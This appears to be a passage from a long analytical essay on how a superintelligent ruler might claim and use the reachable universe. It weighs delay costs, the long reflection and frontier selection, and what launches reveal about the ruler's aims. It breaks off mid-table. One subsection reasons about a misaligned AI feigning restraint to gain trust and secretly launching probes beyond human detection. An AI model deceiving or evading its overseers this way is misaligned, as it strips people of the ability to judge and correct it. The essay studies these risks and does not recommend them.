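Bostrom made the best-known estimate of that loss. He argued that because galaxies last for billions of years, a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. He defines existential risk as the danger that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. A steward that irreversibly committed the stars to a worthless purpose would cause the second outcome.

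Simple proportion gives the same figure. If resources yield value at a steady rate for L years, a delay of d years loses a fraction d/L of that value. If L is one billion, a delay of 10 million years loses 1%, and a delay of a thousand years loses one part in a million. Ord's figure, a yearly loss of one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies, gives a smaller loss of one part in 5 million over a thousand years.

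Bostrom's figure reflects the time during which starlight goes unused. Ord's counts a separate loss, the galaxies that move out of reach before anyone sets off. The table compares both with the chance of a catastrophe during the wait, assuming a risk of one in a million per year.

| Delay | Lost use, with L at one billion years | Galaxies lost from reach | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
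| 1,000 years | 0.0001% | 0.00002% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 0.02% | 63% |
| 10 million years | 1% | 0.2% | 99.995% |

A steward that postpones both launching and using resources suffers the first two losses. One that launches immediately and deliberates afterwards avoids the second loss, but that loss is only about a sixth of a very small total. Avoiding it would be a poor reason to hurry in an empty universe, so the case for claiming resources first depends mainly on someone else wanting the same galaxies.

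The last column matters far more. Even a one-in-a-million risk per year of an event such as the steward breaking down or a faction seizing its launchers means an expected loss a thousand times larger than the lost use. Waiting loses little only if the steward has already reduced that risk to around one in a billion per year.

### When waiting is expensive

Bostrom noted that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that no other civilization will colonize parts of it before we arrive. Distant aliens make claiming resources only slightly more urgent, as the grabby model showed, but a faction at home that is about to launch its own probe makes it far more urgent.

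A steward might hope to keep its options open by watching the sky and launching only when it saw somebody coming. This would save very little territory from a fast rival. Suppose a civilization a billion light years away expands toward us at a fraction s of light speed, and the steward's probes are equally fast. If both had launched at the same time, they would meet halfway, 500 million light years from here. If the steward launches only when it sees the rival set out, it keeps a fraction

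1 − s

of that distance, ignoring the expansion of space. At half of light speed it keeps 250 million light years. At 99% it keeps 5 million, which covers little more than the Local Group. To preserve its option on distant galaxies, the steward has to send something there in advance.

Discounting future benefits also undermines Bostrom's comparison. At a rate of 1% a year, a benefit delayed by a thousand years keeps only about 1/21,000 of its value. Bostrom says utilitarians usually reject such discounting, although he doubts they can avoid compromising on this if their actions might affect infinitely many people. Still, a steward who discounted this steeply would have little interest in distant galaxies, and would want to use the Sun and perhaps the nearest stars right away.

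Someone with 50 years left to live would get none of the benefits that the stars could have offered if their use were delayed by a thousand years. But a steward could exempt the solar system from the delay, cure aging there, and leave nearly everything else undecided.

### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed making this kind of patience a stage in humanity's future. Humanity would first reduce existential risk and keep it low. It would then spend as long as it needed working out which futures would be best, a stage he called the long reflection, and only then try to bring one about. Ordinary life would go on during the long reflection, but humanity would avoid steps it couldn't take back.

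In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill considers a complete long reflection unlikely but an ideal worth approximating. He hopes for a world where many moral views coexist and better ones can win by persuasion, but no group can permanently impose its values.

The economist Robin Hanson argued against the proposal in 2021. He thought only a powerful world government could prevent irreversible changes for so long, and he feared that such a government would never let the pause end. A steward would already have the power to enforce the pause, but the risk of it never ending would be greater because a steward doesn't age and faces no successor.

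Small delays also add up. If waiting another thousand years always loses about a millionth of the remaining value and might always improve the decision, a steward that considers each extension separately will keep granting them, and after a million extensions a billion years will have passed. The steward therefore needs a rule for stopping, such as a fixed date after which people must vote on whether to continue.

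Reflection might also fail to produce agreement, or produce it for the wrong reasons. People who had lived for centuries under one ruler and relied on it for advice might come to share its opinions without noticing. This is a serious problem for the long reflection, but it doesn't favor using the stars at once, because the ruler would influence an immediate decision too, and people would have less time to notice its influence.

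A more damaging objection is that people often learn what they value by trying things. Nobody can discover what life in a very different society is like by debating it in the solar system. A steward could respond by opening a few star systems to experiments. A thousand star systems would be one ten-billionth of the Virgo Supercluster, so almost all the resources would remain even if every experiment went badly. The steward would still have to protect the people living in those systems.

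### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilization might also wait for a reason unrelated to moral uncertainty. In 2017, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed the aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through the hot season, as a possible explanation of why we see no aliens. It holds that advanced civilizations explore and secure a large region early, then stay mostly inactive until the universe is colder.

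The hypothesis relies on the link between temperature and computing that Ord described. Landauer's principle puts the minimum energy E for erasing one bit at

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Sandberg and his co-authors calculated that a civilization could multiply its total computation by about 10³⁰ by waiting long enough.

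The temperature of the background radiation will eventually halve every 12 billion years, as distances between groups of galaxies double. A drop by a factor of 10³⁰ takes about 100 halvings, or 1.2 trillion years. A civilization waiting for that drop could spend 10 million years on moral philosophy without delaying anything.

This reason to wait applies only to a steward that wants as much computation as possible. A steward that wants biological people to live around Sun-like stars has a reason to start much earlier, because those stars burn for only about ten billion years.

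Bennett, Hanson and Riedel argued in 2019 that the physics doesn't support the hypothesis. Erasing a bit creates entropy (a measure of disorder), which the computer must send elsewhere. Sandberg and his co-authors implicitly assumed that it could go only into the background radiation. But today's universe contains vast reservoirs that have not reached their maximum entropy, and a computer can use those instead. One bit of unused order in a reservoir is enough to erase one bit of error, and waiting a trillion years would not improve that ratio.

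Similarly, a billion blank sheets of paper can hold a billion pages of notes whether someone fills them this year or much later. Bennett and his co-authors built a concrete model of the process, which the 2017 paper lacked, to show where the earlier reasoning went wrong.

Their objection removes the enormous reward for waiting, but it doesn't mean that waiting wastes much. A steward that can preserve its supply of order can still use it after deciding what to do. However, the cold of the distant future is no reason for the steward to postpone a decision it can already make.

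### Who may decide

Postponing the decision also leaves open who will eventually make it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate the Moon and other celestial bodies, but MacAskill notes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that nobody has settled which private uses of space resources would violate it. Governments may act before that is settled. Dinner (2026) reported in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* that the US president had asserted America's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law.

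MacAskill would postpone claiming resources as well as using them, for two reasons. First, the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that took resources in the solar system during a brief technological lead could outgrow all its competitors without fighting them. Second, nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, and how people divide them could shape the future for a very long time.

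His suggestions range from informal norms to outright bans. New national laws or treaties could include a clause that makes travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. A stricter clause would allow such travel only after inspectors had verified that its purpose was scientific. Some rules could take effect only after a specified event, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the growth of the space economy to 1% of Earth's. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance, since policymakers regard rapid expansion into space as very unlikely in the next few decades.

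MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. The period could be 20 years or, in a world of very fast minds, a fixed amount of computation. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Countries other than the US were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

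Waiting to claim resources is more cautious than claiming them now and deciding their use later, but it works only as long as everyone who can launch a probe also waits. A ruling superintelligence could enforce the wait at home but not against aliens. If it had good reason to expect alien rivals, it might ask people to approve an early claim on the condition that nobody used the resources without a second approval.

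A supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, discusses possible terms of ownership. In the scenario, which its creators recommend but don't predict, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, an essay critical of the plan, describes one option in the supplement, which is to distribute 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. With Ord's figure of 20 billion reachable galaxies, the first 10% would be about one galaxy for every four people alive today.

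Such a schedule requires someone to hold the remaining resources until it is time to distribute them. If each waiting period were ten times the last, the final 10% would have no owner for 10 billion years, and by then most galaxies that a probe launched today could reach would be out of range. To keep those galaxies available, the steward or some other trustee would have to send probes long before anyone knew who would own them.

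Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests that each colonizing probe might have to carry a superintelligent guardian before it is allowed to leave, to stop settlers from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought adds that launches may have to wait until people have agreed on the guardian's rules. It may also be wise to wait until technology has nearly reached its limits, because only then would people know which dangers the guardian must prevent.

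Dividing resources gradually doesn't settle what the first owners may do with them. In the scenario's epilogue, people can trade their claims for property on Earth, so the rich end up with much of space. The supplement considers making people wait before they sell, which it calls somewhat paternalistic. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* proposes banning sales of the resources that determine how long people can live. It compares free trade in galaxies to the privatization of Soviet industry, in which ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, leaving a few owners in control within a decade.

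The essay argues that an owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as an owner of one. The inequality in value is smaller if each additional year is worth less than the one before. With Bostrom's value of 0.26 for γ, the longer life would be worth about 166 times as much. That is still a very large inequality to make permanent because someone sold a galaxy before understanding what it could do.

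Another option in the essay is to assign only the resources within a thousand light years at first and leave each more distant shell to a future competition or civic process. The first shell would cover a small part of the Milky Way. Later rounds could correct the mistakes of earlier ones, but they would also give people a reason to prepare for them. One commenter warned that people might make copies of themselves to win larger shares. The author replied that the rules could count all of a person's copies as one. That wouldn't stop people from raising many children who shared their aims, though the author thought that forcing such aims on children would violate their rights.

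### Whether a claim can wait

A steward can postpone using a galaxy only if it can keep control of it. Forethought argues that punishment sent from another galaxy would arrive millions of years too late, and that neighbors would have little reason to try. The steward therefore needs guards stationed there with the authority to act alone.

Guards need material and energy, but perhaps very little. A guard built from a trillion kilograms of asteroid would use less than a quintillionth of the mass of a Sun-like star and its planets. It may be enough to stop a small probe from settling, but it wouldn't stop an attacker that had already turned another star system into weapons, unless defense in space is much easier than attack. If it isn't, the steward may have to arm its reserves on the same scale, which would use up the resources it meant to preserve.

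Competition to make claims can waste resources too. Forethought describes a race in which each side converts stars into energy to launch more and faster probes, although nobody knows whether the extra energy would make the probes much faster. The race would reward whichever side was most willing to burn the resources it captured. A steward could reduce the waste by agreeing on borders with its rivals, if it could reach them in time and trust them to comply.

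Claiming resources without using them also affects those who are kept out. If aliens would have filled a galaxy with good lives, a superintelligence that keeps the galaxy empty for a million years while it deliberates prevents those lives for that long. It could reduce this loss by treating its claim as provisional and admitting newcomers when it was confident that they would do no harm. But it would then be deciding which uses were acceptable, and so would have settled part of the question it meant to leave open.

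People who expect a division of resources will also try to influence it. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* reports the supplement's warning that if bargaining power determines people's shares, they will compete for position when they should be cooperating to reduce the risks from AI. A promise to decide later doesn't remove that incentive, since wealth and political influence acquired now may still count when the decision comes. The steward would have to make the promise credible by announcing early that shares won't depend on wealth or influence.

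People would have little power to enforce even a fair promise. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights are more fragile than human survival, and that an AI has no need to respect them. Someone with a certificate for a galaxy depends entirely on the steward, which controls the probes, the guards and the information that comes back. If the steward's aims changed during the wait, the certificate would be worthless. The steward could share control of the guards with people at home, but new instructions would take millions of years to reach guards in distant galaxies. The steward must therefore decide before launch how much the guards may do without asking.

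## What the fact and speed of expansion reveal about a ruler's aims

Humans on Earth will see their ruler's launches long before they learn why it wants distant galaxies. They can infer something about its aims from the launches only if a steward and a keeper differ in how likely they are to make them.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. The odds on a steward are the probability that the ruler is a steward divided by the probability that it is a keeper. Once people see the ruler expand,

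new odds = old odds × P(expands | steward) / P(expands | keeper)

Here P(expands | steward) is the probability that a ruler would expand if it were a steward. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the launches do not change the odds.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that people have no idea which ruler they have, so they put the chance of a steward at 50%. They think a steward would have a 90% chance of expanding and a keeper a 95% chance. If they then see launches, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947, and their belief in a steward falls from 50% to about 49%. If they see the ruler stay at home, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.05, or 2, and their belief rises from 50% to about 67%.

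Launches change the belief so little because people expected them anyway. On these figures, 92.5% of rulers would expand. Restraint is more surprising, so it changes the belief more, but it isn't conclusive. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that the ruler was a steward would raise that to 18% after seeing restraint and lower it to 9.5% after seeing launches.

Launches would be alarming only if stewards rarely made them. Suppose a keeper would expand with probability 0.95, and that we initially consider a keeper and a steward equally likely. Seeing expansion would then lower the probability of a steward below 10% only if a steward would expand less than about 11% of the time. Such a low figure is hard to defend, since even a steward that sees no value in creating new people has reasons to keep a few backups around other stars.

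The scale of expansion could reveal more about a ruler's aims than the fact that it expanded. A steward that wanted only backups would have no use for a million galaxies. Suppose 60% of stewards and 90% of keepers would send probes beyond the Milky Way. Seeing such probes would then lower a 50% belief that the ruler is a steward to 40%. That is far from proof that it is a keeper, because a steward that fears rivals or wants to create good lives would send them too.

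### Restraint that a keeper could fake

The 67% figure rests on the assumption that a keeper stays home only when it doesn't want to expand. But a keeper that does want to expand might delay to win people's trust, just as it might stage small displays of kindness.

Let q be the chance that a keeper that wants to expand would pretend otherwise. The probability of seeing a keeper stay home is then

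0.05 + 0.95q

When q is about 5%, this probability equals the steward's 0.10, so restraint is not evidence either way. When q is 50%, restraint lowers people's estimate of the probability that the ruler is a steward from 50% to 16%. But a steward may also hold back to deliberate. If half the stewards that will eventually expand wait first, and q is still 50%, the two probabilities are nearly equal again and the estimate after seeing restraint is about 51%.

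A ruler could fake restraint for centuries and lose very little, since waiting a thousand years loses only about one in 5 million of the reachable galaxies. If pretending raised its chance of staying in power by one in a million, it would gain more than it lost. It would risk a large loss only if a rival were about to launch.

A ruler that already had complete control would have no reason to deceive its subjects, so its restraint would be better evidence of its aims. But those subjects couldn't act on what they learned. People who could still replace their ruler would benefit most from knowing its aims, but it would have reason to mislead them.

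A ruler could also launch probes in secret. A single self-replicating probe could build others at the next star, so the ruler could get most of the benefits of expansion without people at home noticing. Apparent restraint is therefore good evidence of a ruler's aims only if people can check for launches with instruments the ruler doesn't control.

### How sure is it that a keeper expands?

The example also assumes that a keeper is very likely to expand. In the table, the steward's probability stays at 0.90, nobody is faking, and the starting belief in a steward is 50%.

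| Chance that a keeper expands | Belief in a steward after expansion | Belief in a steward after restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 48% | 91% |
| 0.95 | 49% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 64% | 17% |

If many keepers would be content to stay home, launches are weak evidence for a steward and restraint is evidence against one. Even lowering the probability that a keeper expands from 0.99 to 0.90 changes restraint from strong evidence for a steward into no evidence. The main reason to think this probability is high is the instrumental convergence thesis, which several philosophers think is overstated.

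Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that having a lot of resources would help with most goals, and that an agent has good reason to pursue them. The first can be true without the second. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become one because they would rather spend their time on other things. To predict whether a superintelligence will expand, we need to know how much it values expansion compared with what it would give up for it.

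One reply is that a superintelligence would give up very little by expanding, and Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations support this for energy. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so we can't call an action's drawbacks small when we don't know the agent's desires. A superintelligence that hated the thought of distant copies of itself would see a serious drawback in launching even a 30-gram probe.

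Gallow then asks what a superintelligence would do if its desires were chosen at random. In this model, each way the world could turn out gets its own random value. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. If its only options were to launch or to stay, there would be a 50% chance that it launched, as in the last row of the table.

When an agent has more options, it becomes more likely to choose some actions than others. It is somewhat more likely to choose an action with a predictable result, because an action that could lead to many outcomes is worth roughly their average and so is rarely the best available. The agent also tends to choose actions that leave it more choices later. If it sees one prize a day for ten days and can take only one, it takes the first only if it likes that prize best, so nine times out of ten it waits.

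Expansion would give a keeper more choices, but its results are hard to predict. Gallow discussed this conflict in a reply to readers of a draft. The preference for having more choices later favors plans to gain power, while the preference for predictability counts against them, and Gallow had no idea which effect would be stronger.

The figure of one half shouldn't be taken as a forecast, however. In Gallow's model, we can't infer anything about how much an agent values a world with a million and one paperclips from how much it values a world with a million. Most goals that people describe, or would try to build into a machine, are more orderly. For example, an agent that always prefers more paperclips could obviously use another star to make them. Gallow accepts that training might produce particular desires, but sets that possibility aside to test what follows from rationality alone.

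Superintelligences that don't care about power would also seldom end up ruling a planet, as a keeper does. Keepers are therefore probably more likely than other superintelligences to want to expand to the stars as well.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He doubts that the claim predicts much in general, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A ruling superintelligence without rivals is such an agent, so the claim is more reliable for it than for AI systems in general.

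*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a different objection, that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Even if power would serve many of an AI's goals, it doesn't follow that the AI would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to gain it. This is a good objection to predictions that an AI will seize control of people, but it is much weaker against predictions that a keeper will take lifeless stars, because taking them need not harm anyone the keeper cares about.

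### Aims that are easy to satisfy

Some goals don't require expanding into space. Gallow imagines a superintelligence that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind would delay the milk, so it would do neither.

Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips shows how such a goal could still lead to expansion, since the agent might gather resources to keep checking its count. It would always have a reason to check again if it wanted the highest possible chance of success, but not if it were satisfied with being 99.9% sure. We don't know which attitude a keeper would have.

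The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a related difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, which argues that Bostrom's argument needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. On one common account, an action promotes a goal by making it more likely. Acquiring a second galaxy then does not promote a goal that is already certain to be achieved, though it could do a lot for one that is only very likely.

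There is one simple result in favor of expansion, but it comes with conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider an agent that gains new options while keeping all the old ones. If the old options are worth as much as before and using them takes nothing extra, the best result the agent can expect cannot get worse. In symbols, if Π₁ is the set of plans it had and Π₂ is a larger set that contains them, then

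best value in Π₂ ≥ best value in Π₁

The two sides may be equal, so the result doesn't show that new options will help. It also assumes that the options arrive without effort or side effects, whereas acquiring resources takes time, changes the environment and can provoke others.

Suppose a keeper has a 95% chance of achieving its aim if it stays home, and the resources of other stars would raise this to 96%. If launching also carried a 2% chance of provoking a response that defeated the aim, its overall chance would be about 94%, and it would do better to stay. A secure ruler has little to fear from its subjects, but such a response might come from aliens or from its own distant copies. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even where an ideal agent would gain from more resources, a trained system may not notice the opportunity or act on it.

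These objections make it unsafe to assume that a keeper is almost certain to expand. Suppose 80% of keepers have open-ended aims and a 98% chance of expanding, while the other 20% have easily satisfied aims and a 40% chance. A keeper then has about an 86% chance of expanding. If a steward has a 90% chance, seeing launches would raise a 50% belief that the ruler is a steward to 51%. These numbers are invented, but even a modest share of easily satisfied keepers is enough to cancel the weak evidence against a steward in the first example.

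### Eudaimonians and Locusts

If both kinds of ruler expand, people might hope to tell them apart by speed, since they might naturally expect a ruler that wants only more territory to expand faster than one that wants people to live well.

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler's essay on the values of space-faring civilizations, discusses an example by the researcher Carl Shulman that casts doubt on this. In 2012, Shulman imagined two civilizations that start near each other at about the same time, in an otherwise uninhabited reachable universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with many people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to spread as quickly as possible.

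Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they can copy the Locusts' strategy until their probes reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start using resources to give people good lives.

The Eudaimonians' probes do have to carry extra instructions about what to do after the expansion. But any such probe already needs an enormous amount of information to navigate, repair itself and build industry from raw rock. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might increase the stored data by one part in a billion. They could even be a single order to obey later messages from home. Since the data would be only a small part of the probe's mass, he suggested that the instructions might slow the probe by about a trillionth.

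Over a journey of 10 billion light years, a trillionth is a hundredth of a light year. A Eudaimonian probe travelling near the speed of light would arrive about four days after its rival. Small differences in the distances between stars, or a collision with dust, would matter far more.

The expansion of space puts everything beyond some 16.5 billion light years permanently out of reach, so the race ends before a speed advantage of a trillionth produces more than a trivial gap. The advantage would become important only if the race never ended. After a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would be a trillion light years ahead and could have surrounded the Eudaimonians.

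The Locusts might try to gain an advantage by burning resources, for example by taking whole solar systems apart to launch slightly faster probes. Shulman replied that the Eudaimonians would do the same for as long as it won them more territory than it used up. As the reachable universe filled, there would be less territory left to win, so they could stop and would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached. Both sides would waste some resources, but the Eudaimonians could still use most of their share for good lives.

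If Shulman is right, people at home can learn almost nothing about their ruler's aims from the speed of its probes. They couldn't measure a difference of a trillionth, and a steward that took the race seriously would have chosen the same engines as a keeper. Also, once a steward's probes travel at 99% of the speed of light, a keeper's can be at most about 1% faster.

### Selection at the frontier

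Robin Hanson had earlier described a race that would go much worse for the Eudaimonians. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A probe, which he calls a seed, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony that sends out more seeds. If each colony launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, then each colony founds on average

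N / A

new colonies, as long as there are enough empty oases.

Hanson shows that this number falls to 1 at the leading edge. Suppose a colony launches a million seeds and ten survive. Its descendants could launch a little sooner or fly a little farther, lose more seeds, and still not die out. Those that did would pull ahead of the rest. This continues until the survivors can go no faster without dying out, which in this example happens when only one of every million seeds survives.

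Colonies under such pressure would devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light year, halving that risk raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million. A million tough seeds would then produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

In this model, the first settlers' aims don't matter, because after enough generations the colonists at the frontier are those who value whatever keeps them there. Descendants who fall behind inherit the same preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of building lasting societies. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks almost untouched.

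In Hanson's model, a region full of unused starlight could be what a very fast expansion leaves behind, so it isn't necessarily the territory of a modest ruler. Colonists in a hurry may not have time for projects such as surrounding a star with solar collectors. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that matter around each star was intercepting less than 1% of its light, and argues that this is compatible with a wave of colonists having passed through long ago.

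The model also suggests that the fastest expanders may not leave home first. If the risk per light year is constant, colonists at the leading edge wait until growth at their oasis begins to slow, because while industry is growing quickly, a ton of machinery left to multiply will soon be able to launch many more seeds than it could today. Hanson thinks the same may apply to our own solar system. A ruler that wants to reach as many galaxies as possible might therefore wait years before launching, while one worried about rebels might rush to launch its first working probe.

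Hanson's conclusion assumes that colonists' values vary or change, that each colony is free to act on its own values, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis before a seed arrives. It also assumes that the wave lasts long enough for selection to take effect. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson treated the colonies' freedom to act on their own values as an open question. He expected the mix of "personalities" among our descendants to depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A ruling superintelligence would be an extreme case of coordination.

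The number of generations matters as well. Suppose two groups of colonists start out the same size, but one founds 0.1% fewer colonies in each generation because it puts some resources into welfare. After three generations, it is still 99.7% as large as the other. After 10,000 generations, the other group outnumbers it by about 22,000 to 1.

*Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights to other galaxies involve only a few generations. But the paper also notes that their plan doesn't aim for maximum speed, and that competition within a civilization might push settlers toward a different plan. A steward can therefore use direct flights to preserve its aims only if nobody is overtaking it with short hops.

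### Which values win

Buhler's selection thesis generalizes Hanson's argument. Some values favor expansion more than others. For example, an agent that wants to spread for its own sake will probably take more territory than one that worries about polluting space. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect the agents with the most territory to have values that favor expansion. Buhler considers this nearly trivial but is much less sure how strong the effect is.

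Selection for expansionist values could operate within a civilization or between civilizations. Within a civilization, factions with these values would gradually gain control of more resources. Between civilizations, those with more expansionist values end up with more territory. Buhler thinks selection within a civilization would be far stronger if it occurred, because factions have more room to compete and change. If a civilization fixes its values before it expands, only selection between civilizations remains.

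The essay also calls the main argument against strong selection the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". Like Shulman's Eudaimonians, agents with many different values could all claim space first and pursue what they want later. Selection would then do little to favor some values over others. Buhler finds this argument thought-provoking but far from conclusive.

One reader of the essay guessed that selection between civilizations would be extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. Strong selection needs many different agents competing for a long time. The reader wrote that people competing to control advanced AI today seem more power-hungry than average, but not drastically so. Buhler replied that the relevant race has hardly begun, because nobody is settling space yet.

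A ruler without rivals at home has largely escaped this kind of selection. Its values may reflect the contest that brought it to power, but once it rules, no faction can outgrow it without its permission. Selection would start again if the ruler allowed distant settlements to govern themselves.

### Whether concern about suffering slows an expander

Buhler thinks Shulman's argument fails for an important group of values, those that include preventing suffering. Eudaimonians who only want to create happy lives can expand first and create them later, but agents who also want to prevent suffering have work to do before they expand.

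Suppose two rulers value happiness, but one hates suffering and the other ignores it. Suppose also that expanding as fast as possible would cause one unit of suffering for every ten units of happiness. The ruler that ignores suffering can launch at once, because the suffering doesn't matter to it. The other has to decide whether to accept the suffering or spend time reducing it.

Some of this work can't wait, because the software that runs the expansion might be able to suffer, and the harm would then begin with the first launches. Before probes meet other civilizations, they need a way to avoid a terrible war. A ruler that hates suffering also has more to fear from someone tampering with its values, because a small change might turn a plan to create happy minds into one to create miserable minds.

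Cautious people also wouldn't achieve much by joining a careless faction to try to reform it. Buhler expects the faction to push out members who slow it down and keep those who don't complain much.

How much territory is lost by delaying expansion for safety work depends on how far apart the competitors start. If two civilizations start hundreds of millions of light years apart and one spends 10,000 years on safety work before expanding, the border between them moves only slightly. But factions on the same planet start from the same place, so at equal speeds, one that leaves 10,000 years late reaches every galaxy after its rival.

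Faster probes could make up for that delay over long distances. At 80% of light speed, a trip of a billion light years takes 1.25 billion years, ignoring the expansion of space. Probes that were 0.0008% faster would arrive first despite leaving 10,000 years later. To reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, first, they would have to be about 0.3% faster. The cautious faction would still lose the Milky Way to the careless one, which might use its head start there to block further launches.

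Another reader of Buhler's essay asked how many routes lead to fully mature technology. Nobody knows whether every route requires software that suffers. If every route does, civilizations that refuse to build such software will lose to those that build it. If there are many routes and some don't require it, cautious civilizations can take one of those and may lose very little.

Buhler's argument suggests that people under a single ruler might learn something about its aims from how long it waits to expand. A steward might spend decades testing its probes for the capacity to suffer, while a keeper would launch as soon as it could. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of stewards and 30% of keepers would wait at least a century after they were able to launch. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would, after seeing such a wait, put the chance of a steward at 67%. But the percentages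 could easily be reversed, since a steward might hurry because it feared rebels, and a keeper might wait for its industry to grow or for people to start trusting it.

### Fixed values, faithful copies and defended stars

Shulman and Hanson reach different conclusions mostly because they make different assumptions about what happens after launch. In Shulman's example, a probe still has its original goals when it arrives billions of years later. In Hanson's, colonists have different goals, and conditions at the frontier favor some of those goals over others.

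A ruler may tend to keep its goals fixed, since an agent that changes what it wants is less likely to get what it wants now. Gallow's model gives some support for this tendency but doesn't guarantee it. In the model, an agent will later choose between two prizes and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose prize A. If it keeps its current desires, it will get whichever prize it likes better. When the values of the possible outcomes are random and come from the same distribution, the agent prefers to keep its desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

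A steward may also want its values to stay open to correction, especially if it is unsure what is good or acts for people who are still making up their minds. In reply to a reader, Buhler notes that an AI whose overseers can change its values would let competition between human values continue. The steward could reduce this danger by sending out probes with fixed orders to hold territory and leaving open only how the territory is used, but those orders would need to be right the first time.

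Copying errors are a smaller problem for machines than for living things, because a probe can carry several copies of its instructions and compare them. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong there is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about one in 10¹⁷. In 1998 a correspondent suggested to Hanson that mutations would produce settlers who stayed behind the frontier. Hanson found this plausible but said it wasn't clear how much such colonizers would mutate.

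However, careful copying can't correct a mistake in the original, stop a machine from changing its aims as it learns, or prevent someone from editing the instructions on purpose. Still, Shulman estimates that a Eudaimonian probe that lost its instructions about welfare would become only a trillionth faster, so the error would do damage where it occurred but would hardly spread through selection. A change that made probes attack their neighbors would be much more dangerous.

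Whether that change would succeed depends on defense. In Hanson's model, the first seed to land keeps the oasis, and he ignores differences in what it takes to defend one. Shulman's Eudaimonians depend even more on keeping what they settle, because they plan to hold galaxies for a long time before using them. If attackers could take settled stars, the Eudaimonians would have to keep devoting resources to weapons after the race ended.

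A simple calculation shows how much could be left for welfare. Suppose that capturing a star takes d times as many resources as defending it, and that an attacker puts everything from one similar star into the attempt. The owner gets no outside help. The largest share of its resources that it can safely spend on something other than defense is

1 − 1/d

If attacking takes ten times as many resources as defending, the owner can spend 90% on good lives. If it takes twice as many, the owner can spend 50%, and if it takes the same amount, nothing is left. Even at a ratio of ten to one, attackers who combined the resources of ten stars would leave the owner nothing to spend on good lives.

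A steward might try to prevent such attacks by enforcing property rights across its territory. In a 1998 email exchange about his model, Hanson explained why this would be difficult at the frontier. Without property rights, colonists already travel at the highest speed they can sustain, so enforcing them could only slow the wave. Anyone who then illegally moved ahead of the wave would be very hard to catch, because the resources needed for the chase grow roughly exponentially with the lead. His correspondent, Wei Dai, accepted that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area.

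A steward that wanted guards in distant galaxies would therefore have to send them on the first probes, travelling as fast as any outlaw. A keeper that wanted the same galaxies for computers would have to send much the same machines at much the same speed.

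## Whether the uses of claimed resources could tell the two apart

A steward and a keeper that launch the same probes could still do very different things when the probes arrive. The steward might fill a galaxy with people, while the keeper might turn it into computers that calculate digits of pi. People who can't tell from the launches which kind of ruler they have might therefore be able to tell from how it uses the stars, but only if the two rulers want different things built and people can find out what was built.

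### From strong utopia to strong dystopia

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), the AI researcher Nate Soares sorts futures into seven grades. He credits the grades mostly to Rob Bensinger, who expanded the essay from Soares's draft. The grades apply to the part of the universe that humanity could reach before meeting the limit set by cosmic expansion or a border defended by another civilization.

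| Grade | What becomes of the reachable universe |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | It realizes at least 95% of its potential value |
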